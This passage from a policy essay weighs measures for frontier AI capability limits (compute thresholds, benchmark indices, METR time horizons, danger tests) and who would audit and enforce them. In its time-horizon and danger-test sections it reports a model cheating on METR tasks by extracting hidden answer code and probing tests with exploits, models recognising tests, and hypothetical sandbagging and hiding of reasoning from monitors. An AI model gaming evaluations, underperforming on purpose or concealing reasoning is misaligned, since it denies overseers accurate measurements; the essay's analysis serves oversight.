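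The laboratory would also need a stock of secret test sets and a way to compare scores across them. It could keep a few older models as references, much as other laboratories keep standard weights. When it retired a test set, it would run the reference models on the old set and the new one. If they all scored 0.02 bits per byte higher on the new set, it could move the limit by the same amount. If one model's score rose by 0.01 and another's by 0.05, the sets would be measuring different things, and the laboratory would have to include that disagreement in its margin of error.

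Finally, the laboratory would need access that most outsiders do not have. To calculate L, it has to know the probability that the base model gave to every token in the test, which it cannot get from a chatbot's answers. It would also need proof that the weights it tested were the ones Ostler went on to use, such as a recorded digital fingerprint of the file. Ostler might refuse to hand over the weights, since they are what a thief would most want to steal. The laboratory could instead run its own software on Ostler's computers, but then Ostler's engineers might be able to copy the secret test.

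## Can compute, benchmarks, task length or danger tests serve instead?

Two laboratories should get nearly the same result when they measure a model's perplexity, but perplexity misses much of what later training adds. Developers and regulators already use four other measures. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A benchmark index combines scores from many tests. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Danger tests each check for one harmful ability, such as breaking into computers.

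None of the four does well on everything a capability limit needs:

| | Training compute | Benchmark index | Time horizon | Danger tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined quantity | Yes | Yes, but the scale can shift | Only after fixing a success rate and a rule on cheating | A different one for each danger |
| Repeatability | Within about 30% | Good for plain questions, worse with tools | Poor for the strongest models | Poor when the test involves people |
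| Comparability between developers | Good | Good if one laboratory tests everyone | Good if one laboratory tests everyone | Only with shared tests |
| Link to harm | Weak | Weak | Moderate, for software work | Strongest |
| Resistance to gaming | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Available before training ends | Yes, even before it starts | On partly trained models | On partly trained models, slowly | On partly trained models, slowly |

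### Training compute

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives two American examples of thresholds. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set one at 10²⁶ FLOP, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, set one at $100 million in training costs.

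The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that developers should generally count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, from pretraining to later training. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. Developers can leave out compute used for evaluations, for experiments that only taught their staff something, and for training the "parent" model in distillation, where a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one.

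The guidelines give two ways to estimate the total. For many language models, compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of training tokens. If Ostler trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, the estimate is 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The other method multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. If Ostler runs 10,000 chips for 30 days at 40% of each chip's peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the estimate is 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Agreement this close would be good evidence that the figure is right.

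Developers may use any method if they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. If Ostler estimates 8 × 10²⁴, the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold of 10²⁵. The guidelines compare the estimate itself with the threshold, so Ostler would not have to notify the Commission yet, but it would have to keep monitoring its total. If the rule allowed for the 30% error, Ostler's duties would begin at an estimate of about 7.7 × 10²⁴.

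The main advantage of a compute limit is that it could stop a developer from building a model at all, whereas the other three measures need at least a partly trained model. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they start and to notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to pass the threshold.

### Why the same compute buys more each year

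Compute measures what goes into a model, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for building a model with frontier capabilities under a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model it already has, or let the model do much more computation when it answers.

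*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that training a model to use longer reasoning can improve performance significantly with very little compute. Ostler might spend 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pretraining and then 5 × 10²³ on reasoning training. The total would still be under 10²⁵, even if the last 5% of the compute had doubled the number of problems the model could solve.

Distillation is another way around a compute limit. Suppose a company outside the agreement trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and sells access to it. Ostler could train a much smaller model on that model's answers. Under the Commission's method, Ostler would count the compute for generating any private training data, but not the 10²⁶ FLOP used to train the original model.

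None of the training-compute thresholds that *Beyond Training* surveys cover inference, the computation a model does in use. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests scoring models by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. If the weights were equal, a model trained with a tenth of another's compute would get the same score if it used ten times as much compute per answer. This is closer to how reasoning models behave, but a developer can't calculate the score in advance because it doesn't control how much inference compute its customers will use.

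Verification is also weak. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime can independently check, by technical means, whether developers report compute accurately or disclose every relevant run. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, discuss comparing the results of the two estimation methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

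### Revising the threshold

The EU has been under pressure to change its threshold almost since the rules began. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold by itself through a delegated act. By April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, even though Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

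Whether the compute threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission does not read this as a fixed level. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that the compute frontier developers use in training doubles about every six months. At that rate, a threshold of 10²⁵ would have to rise to 1.6 × 10²⁶ after two years to keep covering only the leading models.

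A compute threshold meant to limit capability has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If developers need only a third as much compute each year to reach the same ability (an assumed rate), a limit that starts at 10²⁵ floating-point operations has to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years, or it will permit much more capable models than intended. The AI Act's threshold can't serve both as a capability limit and as a way to spare smaller European companies, because raising it for them would make it less useful as a limit.

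*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for compute limits in international agreements. Four of them include a cap on training compute that nobody may exceed. The cap is 10²⁴ FLOP in one proposal, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. This thousandfold range suggests that nobody can yet work out the right cap from the harm they want to prevent.

Two of these proposals also limit how fast a computing cluster may run. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes nearly four months at a maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second and more than three years at 10¹⁹, so the lower limit would give inspectors far more time to notice an undeclared run.

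### Benchmark indices

Benchmark scores are little help in comparing models that all fail nearly everything or all get nearly everything right, so any one benchmark is useful for only a while. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a way to put easy and hard benchmarks on one scale. Epoch uses this method for the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The method comes from item-response theory, which exam designers use to compare pupils who took different exams. Epoch estimates the difficulty of every test and the ability of every model together, by finding the values that best explain the scores. The size of a point is arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale with two models, which according to *Frontier Lag* (2026) are Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

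An invented example with three models shows how this works:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not tested | 130 (fixed) |
| B | 80% | 30% | 150 (fixed) |
| C | Not tested | 60% | 168 |

In a simple version of the method, each extra point of ability multiplies a model's odds of success by the same amount. On the easy test, A's odds are 1 to 1 and B's are 4 to 1, so the 20 points between them correspond to a fourfold increase in odds. On the hard test, C's odds are 3.5 times B's, which puts C about 18 points above B. C therefore scores 168, even though A and C did not take the same test.

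This also shows why scores can change after the fact. If a laboratory gives B better tools and B solves 40% of the hard test instead of 30%, C's odds are only 2.25 times B's, and C's score falls to 162 even though nobody has retested or altered C. Under a limit of 165, C would go from breach to compliance. With dozens of benchmarks and many models, one new result usually shifts scores less than this, but a model close to the limit could still cross it. A standards body could avoid this by freezing one edition of the index, but it would then have to convert the limit each time it adopted a new edition.

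The tests can't be frozen for long either. In the example, C would get about 93% on the easy test and a model 20 points better would get 98%, a difference barely detectable with 100 questions. The two real models that fix Epoch's scale are 20 points apart and came out 14 months apart. At that rate, if the best model now scores 50% on a test, the best model in a little over two years would score 94%.

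In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, an outside study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest combining six benchmarks into an index. The benchmarks cover knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Their weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the combinations of scores on which models differ most. The threshold is the score of a reference model. The study uses GPT-4o as an illustration but leaves the real choice to the authority that enforces the law, on legal, policy and risk grounds. It recommends updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the measurement procedure every six months.

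To support their method, they cite a study in which three such combinations accounted for 97% of the variation in benchmark results, which suggests that an index doesn't depend too much on the exact tests. *Frontier Lag*, which audits how academic papers represent AI capability, also gives some support, since two of its main findings kept their direction when it replaced Epoch's index with one from the firm Artificial Analysis. But it had to match percentiles to convert its cutoff to 5.0 points on that index and 94.7 on a third scale, because a limit written for one index has no exact equivalent on another.

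General ability is also a poor guide to any particular danger. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out that coding benchmarks would not help assess a model's abilities in biology. They also list measures against sandbagging, in which companies deliberately underperform on tests. Customers offer some protection against this, because developers like to advertise high scores. If Ostler told buyers that its model solved 90% of a benchmark and the laboratory measured 60%, someone would ask why. A model used only inside Ostler would have no advertised score to compare with the laboratory's result.

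### Time horizons

Task length in hours is easier to picture than a score on an index. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, times people with the right skills on a set of software tasks, then has a model attempt each task several times. It fits a curve in which the model's chance of success falls as the logarithm of the human time rises, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. It estimates the uncertainty by repeating the calculation many times on resampled data.

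A simple curve of this shape is p = 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*), where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% time horizon. If *h* is 8 hours, the model completes about 89% of one-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. Its horizon at an 80% success rate is 2 hours. A four-hour limit would therefore forbid this model if the standard used a 50% success rate, but allow it at 80%. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the time horizon doesn't describe how long the model runs. The model might finish an eight-hour task in ten minutes.

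There are too few long tasks to measure frontier models well. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes METR's set as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Once a model solves most of the day-long tasks, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time is beyond the range of the data, so the estimate depends on the shape of the curve. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. If three programmers at $15,000 a month each spend a month on one task, timing it costs $45,000, and timing fifty such tasks costs more than $2 million.

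In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about the tests METR would run on its work. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

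| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The interval in the second row runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI.

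Each treatment makes some sense. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, which is a reason to count the attempt as a failure. But it might have been able to do the work honestly, and the ability to get past examiners matters for safety. Under a capability limit, the usual method of counting cheating as failure would give a model that cheats more a lower score and make it more likely to pass, so a developer could comply by making its model cheat more.

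A standard could instead require the laboratory to block the exploit and run the task again until it gets an attempt without cheating. This would take longer, and the laboratory would have to spot the cheating first. It would also have to fix the wording of the instructions, since METR believes prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

### Applying a 16-hour limit

Suppose a standard limits models to a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, and a laboratory uses METR's usual scoring. GPT-5.6 Sol, with an estimate of 11.3 hours, would pass if only the estimate had to be within the limit, but would fail if the upper end of its interval, 40 hours, also had to be.

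*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide republished by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), calls a limit on the true value, such as the 16 hours, a tolerance limit. A limit on the measured value is an acceptance limit. The gap between them, called a guard band, makes a laboratory less likely to pass a model whose true value is over 16 hours.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the upper end of the interval is about 3.5 times the estimate. If that ratio stayed the same, the upper end would stay within 16 hours only if the estimate were no more than about 4.5 hours, so the guard band would run from 4.5 to 16 hours. If horizons doubled every four months, a developer would reach 4.5 hours about seven months before 16 hours, so the poor measurement would cause a delay of about seven months.

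A more precise measurement would allow a higher acceptance limit. METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The upper end is 2.2 times the estimate, so the acceptance limit would be about 7.4 hours. This would give developers a good reason to pay for tests with longer tasks and more attempts.

A standard could also set an acceptable probability of being wrong. If the uncertainty above the estimate follows a bell curve in the logarithm of the horizon and matches METR's upper bound, there is about a 30% chance that GPT-5.6 Sol's true horizon is over 16 hours. The model would pass under a rule that tolerated a 33% risk but not under one that tolerated only 5%. According to OIML, choosing the acceptable risk is a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of being wrong.

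If the burden of proof fell on the regulator instead, it would have to show that the lower end of the interval was above 16 hours before it could act. The lower end is 5 hours if cheating counts as failure and 13 hours if the cheating attempts are discarded. The regulator could not act in either case, even though the estimate in the second case is 71 hours.

None of these rules settles how to treat cheating, which determines whether the central value is 11.3, 71 or 270 hours. Only the first passes. The 30% figure and a guard band based on the same interval both depend on METR's usual treatment being the right one. The standard would have to specify a treatment before anyone saw a result, or each side would argue for the one that suited it.

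### Danger tests

Tests of a particular danger are the most clearly connected to harm. For cyberattacks, a laboratory can set up a private network with known flaws and see whether the model breaks in without help. For biology, it can ask the model to find the mistake in an experimental procedure, or run a trial in which beginners try a harmless version of a dangerous task with and without the model.

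Such a trial comes close to what OpenAI's threshold for novices describes, but it needs many participants to produce a clear result. Suppose 12 of 40 beginners succeed with the model (30%), while 6 of another 40 succeed with an ordinary search engine (15%). The observed success rate doubles, but the margin of error on the difference is about 18 percentage points, so the true effect could be anywhere from no help to an increase of 33 points. The laboratory would need about 520 people in each group to reduce the margin to 5 points.

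Results like these help explain why some system cards (the reports developers publish with new models) said in 2026 that the developer "cannot rule out" that a model had reached a danger threshold. This amounts to a strict rule: treat the threshold as reached unless the evidence rules it out. The rule is relatively easy for developers to accept when the consequence is extra safeguards. Under a capability limit, they would have to stop, which would give them much more reason to conclude that they could rule it out. Someone other than the developer would therefore need to decide how much evidence is enough.

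Refusals can also lower a model's score without reducing what it knows. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to a "railfree" version, the final version and the model's raw chain of thought. A danger test that used only the public version would measure the model and its safeguards together. That is useful before a release, but a capability limit needs a measure of the model without its safeguards.

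Models may also notice that they are being tested. METR observed substantial awareness of this in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks, but recognises 30% of them as tests and fails those on purpose. It will score 42% and stay under a 50% limit. The laboratory might catch this by reading the model's chain of thought, and METR is somewhat reassured that so much misbehaviour was visible. It would be more worried by a future model that showed much less, because that model might have learned to hide it.

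Developers can game danger tests too, for example by training a model to do badly on tasks that look like the laboratory's. But they can also lower the score legitimately. If Ostler leaves advanced virology out of its training data and the model really has less knowledge of it, the model is less dangerous and loses little that most customers want. Ostler would get no credit for this under a compute limit or a general index. The laboratory would still have to check how easily someone could add the missing knowledge through further training.

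Danger tests are hard to use during training. A partly trained model may not follow instructions well enough to show what it can do, and a trial with a thousand beginners takes weeks or months, during which training continues. Automatic hacking tests are much faster, so a limit on cyber capability could work during a training run sooner than a limit on biological capability.

### Borrowing from measurement practice

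The OIML guide applies to an item with a single measurable quantity, defined well enough to have essentially one true value. Training compute fits this description reasonably well, but a hacking score fits only if the standard also fixes the tools, the number of attempts and the time allowed. The guide also assumes that the laboratory has corrected for every known systematic error. Weak elicitation is a known systematic error, but laboratories can't correct for it because nobody knows how large it is for a given model.

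UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) explains that a valid decision rule must account for measurement uncertainty, so simply comparing the reading with the limit is not enough. The Commission's treatment of compute is a lenient version of this, since it compares the estimate with the threshold but caps the error at 30%. A standard for task tests could similarly set a maximum margin of error for results. It would then need a rule on whether a model without an acceptable result may continue, and permission to continue would greatly benefit a developer whose model could not be measured within that margin.

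Metrologists also want measurements to be traceable, meaning that a chain of comparisons connects each instrument to an agreed reference. A shop's scales, for example, trace back to a national standard for the kilogram. AI laboratories could keep several older models with fixed weights as references, as they could for perplexity, and check that their tests still gave those models the expected scores. This would detect a faulty setup, but it would not show whether the setup brought out everything a newer and stronger model could do.

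Comparisons between laboratories would reveal more. Suppose five laboratories test the same weights on 200 tasks each, using their own prompts and tools, and report 41%, 44%, 47%, 52% and 61%. The standard deviation of these scores is about 8 points, while the sampling error in each is only about 3.5, so most of the disagreement comes from differences in method. A laboratory that considered only its own sampling error would use a margin of 7 points instead of the roughly 15 implied by the spread between laboratories. The highest score may be the most accurate, if that laboratory was better at elicitation. A standard that averaged the five scores would then understate the model's capability, to the developer's benefit.

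ISO/IEC 42119-8, a project on benchmarking and red teaming, could reduce this spread for question-and-answer benchmarks. Time horizons and hacking tests would probably need another document, because the project covers only text.

### Combining measures

The EU AI Act already combines compute and benchmarks to some extent. Its recitals call for supplementing the compute threshold with benchmarks and indicators of capability. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP can seek an exemption by using benchmark results to argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The European Commission will not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for this exemption, which keeps the assessment of capability separate from that of risk.

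A shared limit could require a developer to stop if a model exceeds the limit on any one of several measures. This would catch more models that are too capable, but it would also cause more false alarms. If each of four independent tests wrongly fails 5% of acceptable models, about 19% of acceptable models will fail at least one. If developers had to stop only when a model failed all four tests, there would be fewer false alarms, but more models that are too capable would get through. If each test misses 20% of these models, about 59% of them will pass at least one test and get through.

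These figures assume that the tests' errors are independent. A model that recognises tests might do badly on the benchmarks, the software tasks and the danger tests together, so three passes could be little more evidence than one. The number of chips a developer used doesn't depend on how the model behaves in tests, which is a good reason to keep compute in the mixture despite its weak link to harm.

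Testing in stages would cost less. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend reserving the more rigorous and expensive safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. Suppose 100 new models appear in a year, and that for each model checking compute costs $1,000, benchmarks cost $50,000 and a full set of danger tests costs $2 million. Running everything on every model would cost about $205 million. If only 20 models have enough compute to need the benchmarks, and only four of those score high enough to need danger tests, the total falls to about $9 million.

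The saving depends on the first stage sorting models correctly. A small model that learned from a much larger one could have used too little compute to reach the second stage, so no laboratory would test it for danger. A regulator could also put five randomly chosen models from the 80 low-compute ones through the full set of tests. That would more than double the bill, to about $19 million, and if only one of the 80 was dangerous, the sample would still have a 94% chance of missing it.

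## Who would write the standard, test the models and act on a failure?

Whichever measure a limit uses, somebody has to choose the figure, run the test and decide what happens when a developer fails. Ostler did all three itself, so it was able to raise its limit from 50% to 75% at a management review. Several outside bodies have offered to take over some of this work, but few of them could make a developer stop.

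### Standards bodies and government institutes

ISO and IEC have the most settled procedure for writing standards. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it now participates in the ISO and IEC committee on AI, though Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees had found the company largely absent.

The same statement describes the work of the Appia Foundation, which has a narrower aim. Developers already have their own practices for assessing risks, reporting on models and responding to incidents, and Appia wants these to work across organisations, countries and the supply chain. A hospital that buys software built on Ostler's model could then read incident reports from Ostler and its competitors in the same format. A common format would help an auditor compare developers, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to choose a lower limit.

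Government AI institutes can test models themselves and don't depend on developers for income. In a 2024 study of their role, Kristina Fort described three groups in which the institutes could help write international standards. The first consists of the countries that signed that year's Seoul Declaration on AI, the second adds China, and the third is open to every country. She thought all three could operate at the same time.

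The American institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its powers are still in dispute. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 provides for government review of powerful models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that the review period fell from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30 in the signed order, after industry objected. Thirty days is probably too short for a biology trial with a thousand beginners.

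OpenAI's policy blueprint, also from June, would make CAISI's evaluations mandatory for the most capable models. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* points out.

On 21 September, OpenAI took a similar line internationally in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. It asked the United States to lead a network of national institutes that would agree on common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* says the standards could cover areas such as measuring capability, tracking progress towards AI that improves itself, and human oversight of automated research. The standards would not create licences or compulsory reviews. Exame's *OpenAI pede que os EUA liderem um padrão global* (2026) adds that CAISI would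 coordinate the network and that each country would decide whether and how to put the standards into law.

Two months later, Pachocki asked for a limit that developers would not pass until they met a condition. The September network could supply the measurements for such a limit but could not enforce it. OpenAI seems to want more than such a network eventually, since its *AI policy window* commits the company to seeking compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

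### The developers' own authority

In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, made the most ambitious proposal, a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American brokerage firms. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the US government would back the body and AI companies would fund it. A board made up mostly of independent technical experts would oversee tests for cyber, biological and deception risks. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the US.

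OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body, with the working title Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The three companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that they would go ahead without it and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The authority does not appear to have launched by early December.

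The loss of government backing matters a good deal because FINRA's power comes from the law. Most American brokerage firms have to join it, the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of its rules, and a firm that FINRA expels generally can't keep dealing with the public. A developer that left the new authority would lose only its membership and perhaps some reputation. Hassabis hopes developers will see testing as a mark of prestige. That may persuade companies to join, but it gives them little reason to stay after a bad result.

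| Body | Who decides | Who pays | What the public sees | Force of its documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | Participating countries, one vote each | Members' fees and sales of standards; employers pay the experts | Finished standards, usually for a fee | None until a law or contract refers to them |
| CEN and CENELEC | National standards bodies | Members, with some EU money | Finished standards, usually for a fee | Presumption of conformity once the Official Journal cites them |
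| OpenAI's proposed network | Each government, for its own country | Presumably governments | Not settled | None unless a country adopts them |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not settled; a mostly independent board in Hassabis's plan | Developers, in Hassabis's plan | Not settled | Not settled |

No body in the table combines speed, technical knowledge and legal force. A workable arrangement would probably have institutes or the new authority write the tests and a legislature decide which results a developer must achieve.

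### What an audit of a frontier developer takes

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit of a company with 150 people working on AI takes about 17.5 auditor days and doesn't include testing any models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes much deeper audits, in which auditors would see non-public information, verify a company's claims about its safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

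They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might test Ostler's public chat model and measure 46%, while an internal research model with better tools reaches 61%. Ostler might also add a tool the week after the audit. Two systems that are safe separately can be dangerous when an engineer connects them. Ostler could protect its website well but its training cluster badly, which would leave the weights open to theft.

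Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much people can rely on an audit's conclusions. The table applies these levels to Ostler's 50% limit. The costs are Brundage and colleagues' own estimates and are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could conclude | What could still be wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; remote access to several versions of a model | No evidence that this model exceeds 50% | Better elicitation might raise the score; Ostler could have another model | $300,000 to $600,000 |
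| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, internal documents, interviews | Ostler ran its tests as it described, and deployed the model it tested | Problems in parts the auditor did not sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; every model, with full records of computing use | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Someone could have tampered with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
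| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, checks on chips, inspections at short notice | Ostler kept to the limit even if it tried hard to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Even AAL-1, the lowest level, includes access to the model's chain of thought and its logits, the raw scores that determine each token's probability. If Ostler provided these for its base model, an auditor could measure log-perplexity within weeks and could check how well a monitor follows the model's reasoning. But the auditor would have to trust Ostler's claim that this was its most capable model. AAL-2 adds statistical signatures that help confirm whether the model under audit is the one in use.

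But a capability limit applies to every model a developer builds, including those it never releases. An auditor who can't rule out a secret training run can't certify that Ostler has kept to the limit, so a certificate would need at least AAL-3. A developers' pact that took effect today would depend on audits that nobody yet knows how to carry out. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment beginning soon.

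Money is a smaller obstacle. Anthropic's June proposal for legislation would cover developers once they spend $1 billion a year on research, and an audit at $5 million a year would cost 0.5% of that. Qualified people are harder to find. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work for organisations that test AI and could expect business from its recommendations, but that doesn't make its account of what a short audit can miss less convincing.

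### The audits developers have promised

September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence contains the most prominent promise of outside audits so far. The National Law Review describes four layers of oversight. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor its models during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure that managers fix the problems.

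According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to check. The companies also aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by the end of January.

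The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into other systems, but does not say what level of any of these is acceptable or how to test for it. The National Law Review notes that the accord sets no penalties or auditor qualifications and does not require anyone to publish the results. If Ostler signed, it could ask an auditor to check that its alarm goes off at 75%, and the auditor could truthfully report that the control operates as intended.

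Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, also complains in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord doesn't define who may carry out assessments or what independence requires. Two developers could therefore fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, and a firm might even assess controls it helped to design. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and outside review of the assessors' own work. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so rules that favoured accredited firms would bring it business. But the gaps are real, and the National Law Review independently found most of them.

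State law is not much more specific about what an auditor should check. California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It does not require an independent audit, and an assessor would naturally work from the framework the developer wrote. OpenAI wants Congress to turn SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law and then bar states from adding their own rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. If Congress did this without setting criteria for auditors, states could not set their own.

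International plans give a bit more detail on what to test but none on enforcement. In Paris on 9 November, seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, backed a joint text that supports independent assessments of misuse and loss of control. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that non-sensitive results would go into a public directory, and that the French presidency's statement gives no timetable or sanctions.

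### Who chooses the auditor

Developers usually choose and pay their own assessors, which can bias the result even if every assessor is honest. In the earlier example, five laboratories tested the same weights and reported 41%, 44%, 47%, 52% and 61%. If the limit were 50% and Ostler could choose the laboratory, it would pass by choosing one of the three that scored it below 50%. If an outside body drew one laboratory at random, Ostler would fail 40% of the time. If the body drew two and counted the higher score, Ostler would fail 70% of the time.

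Laboratories would also learn from seeing which of them get hired. The one that reported 61% may be the best at eliciting capability, and under the present arrangement that skill loses it customers. An assigning body could reverse this incentive by rating laboratories on how much capability they elicit from older reference models and giving more work to the best. The body would have to change the reference models occasionally to keep laboratories from practising on them.

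Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and working for a developer. They would also standardise the terms of engagement, which makes it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3, someone other than the company under audit would have to pay the auditor. Developers could still fund this through a levy if they had no say in who received the money.

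They would put a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" above the auditors, like the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. The developers' planned authority would also certify auditors. But if the developers controlled the authority, they would indirectly choose who may examine them, so who sits on the authority's board matters more than almost anything it writes.

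In September, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, who would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish what they found. Chiodo approves of giving evaluators access to staff, because he thinks an auditor with a million documents and nobody to ask can't get anything done. But he expects that evaluators who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks will become friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators every year might help, but they would leave just as they began to understand the company.

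Anthropic would also keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but it could not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Ostler could reasonably call even a simple result proprietary, because a log-perplexity of 1.12 shows competitors how far it has got. A standard could handle this by listing a few things that a developer may never redact, such as whether the model passed, when the test took place and which models it covered.

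Models may behave differently with evaluators than with the public. Krywko reports on an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. An evaluator using an employee's account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does. The reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had identified the user, but the reasoning of newer models no longer does.

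### What a failed test would lead to

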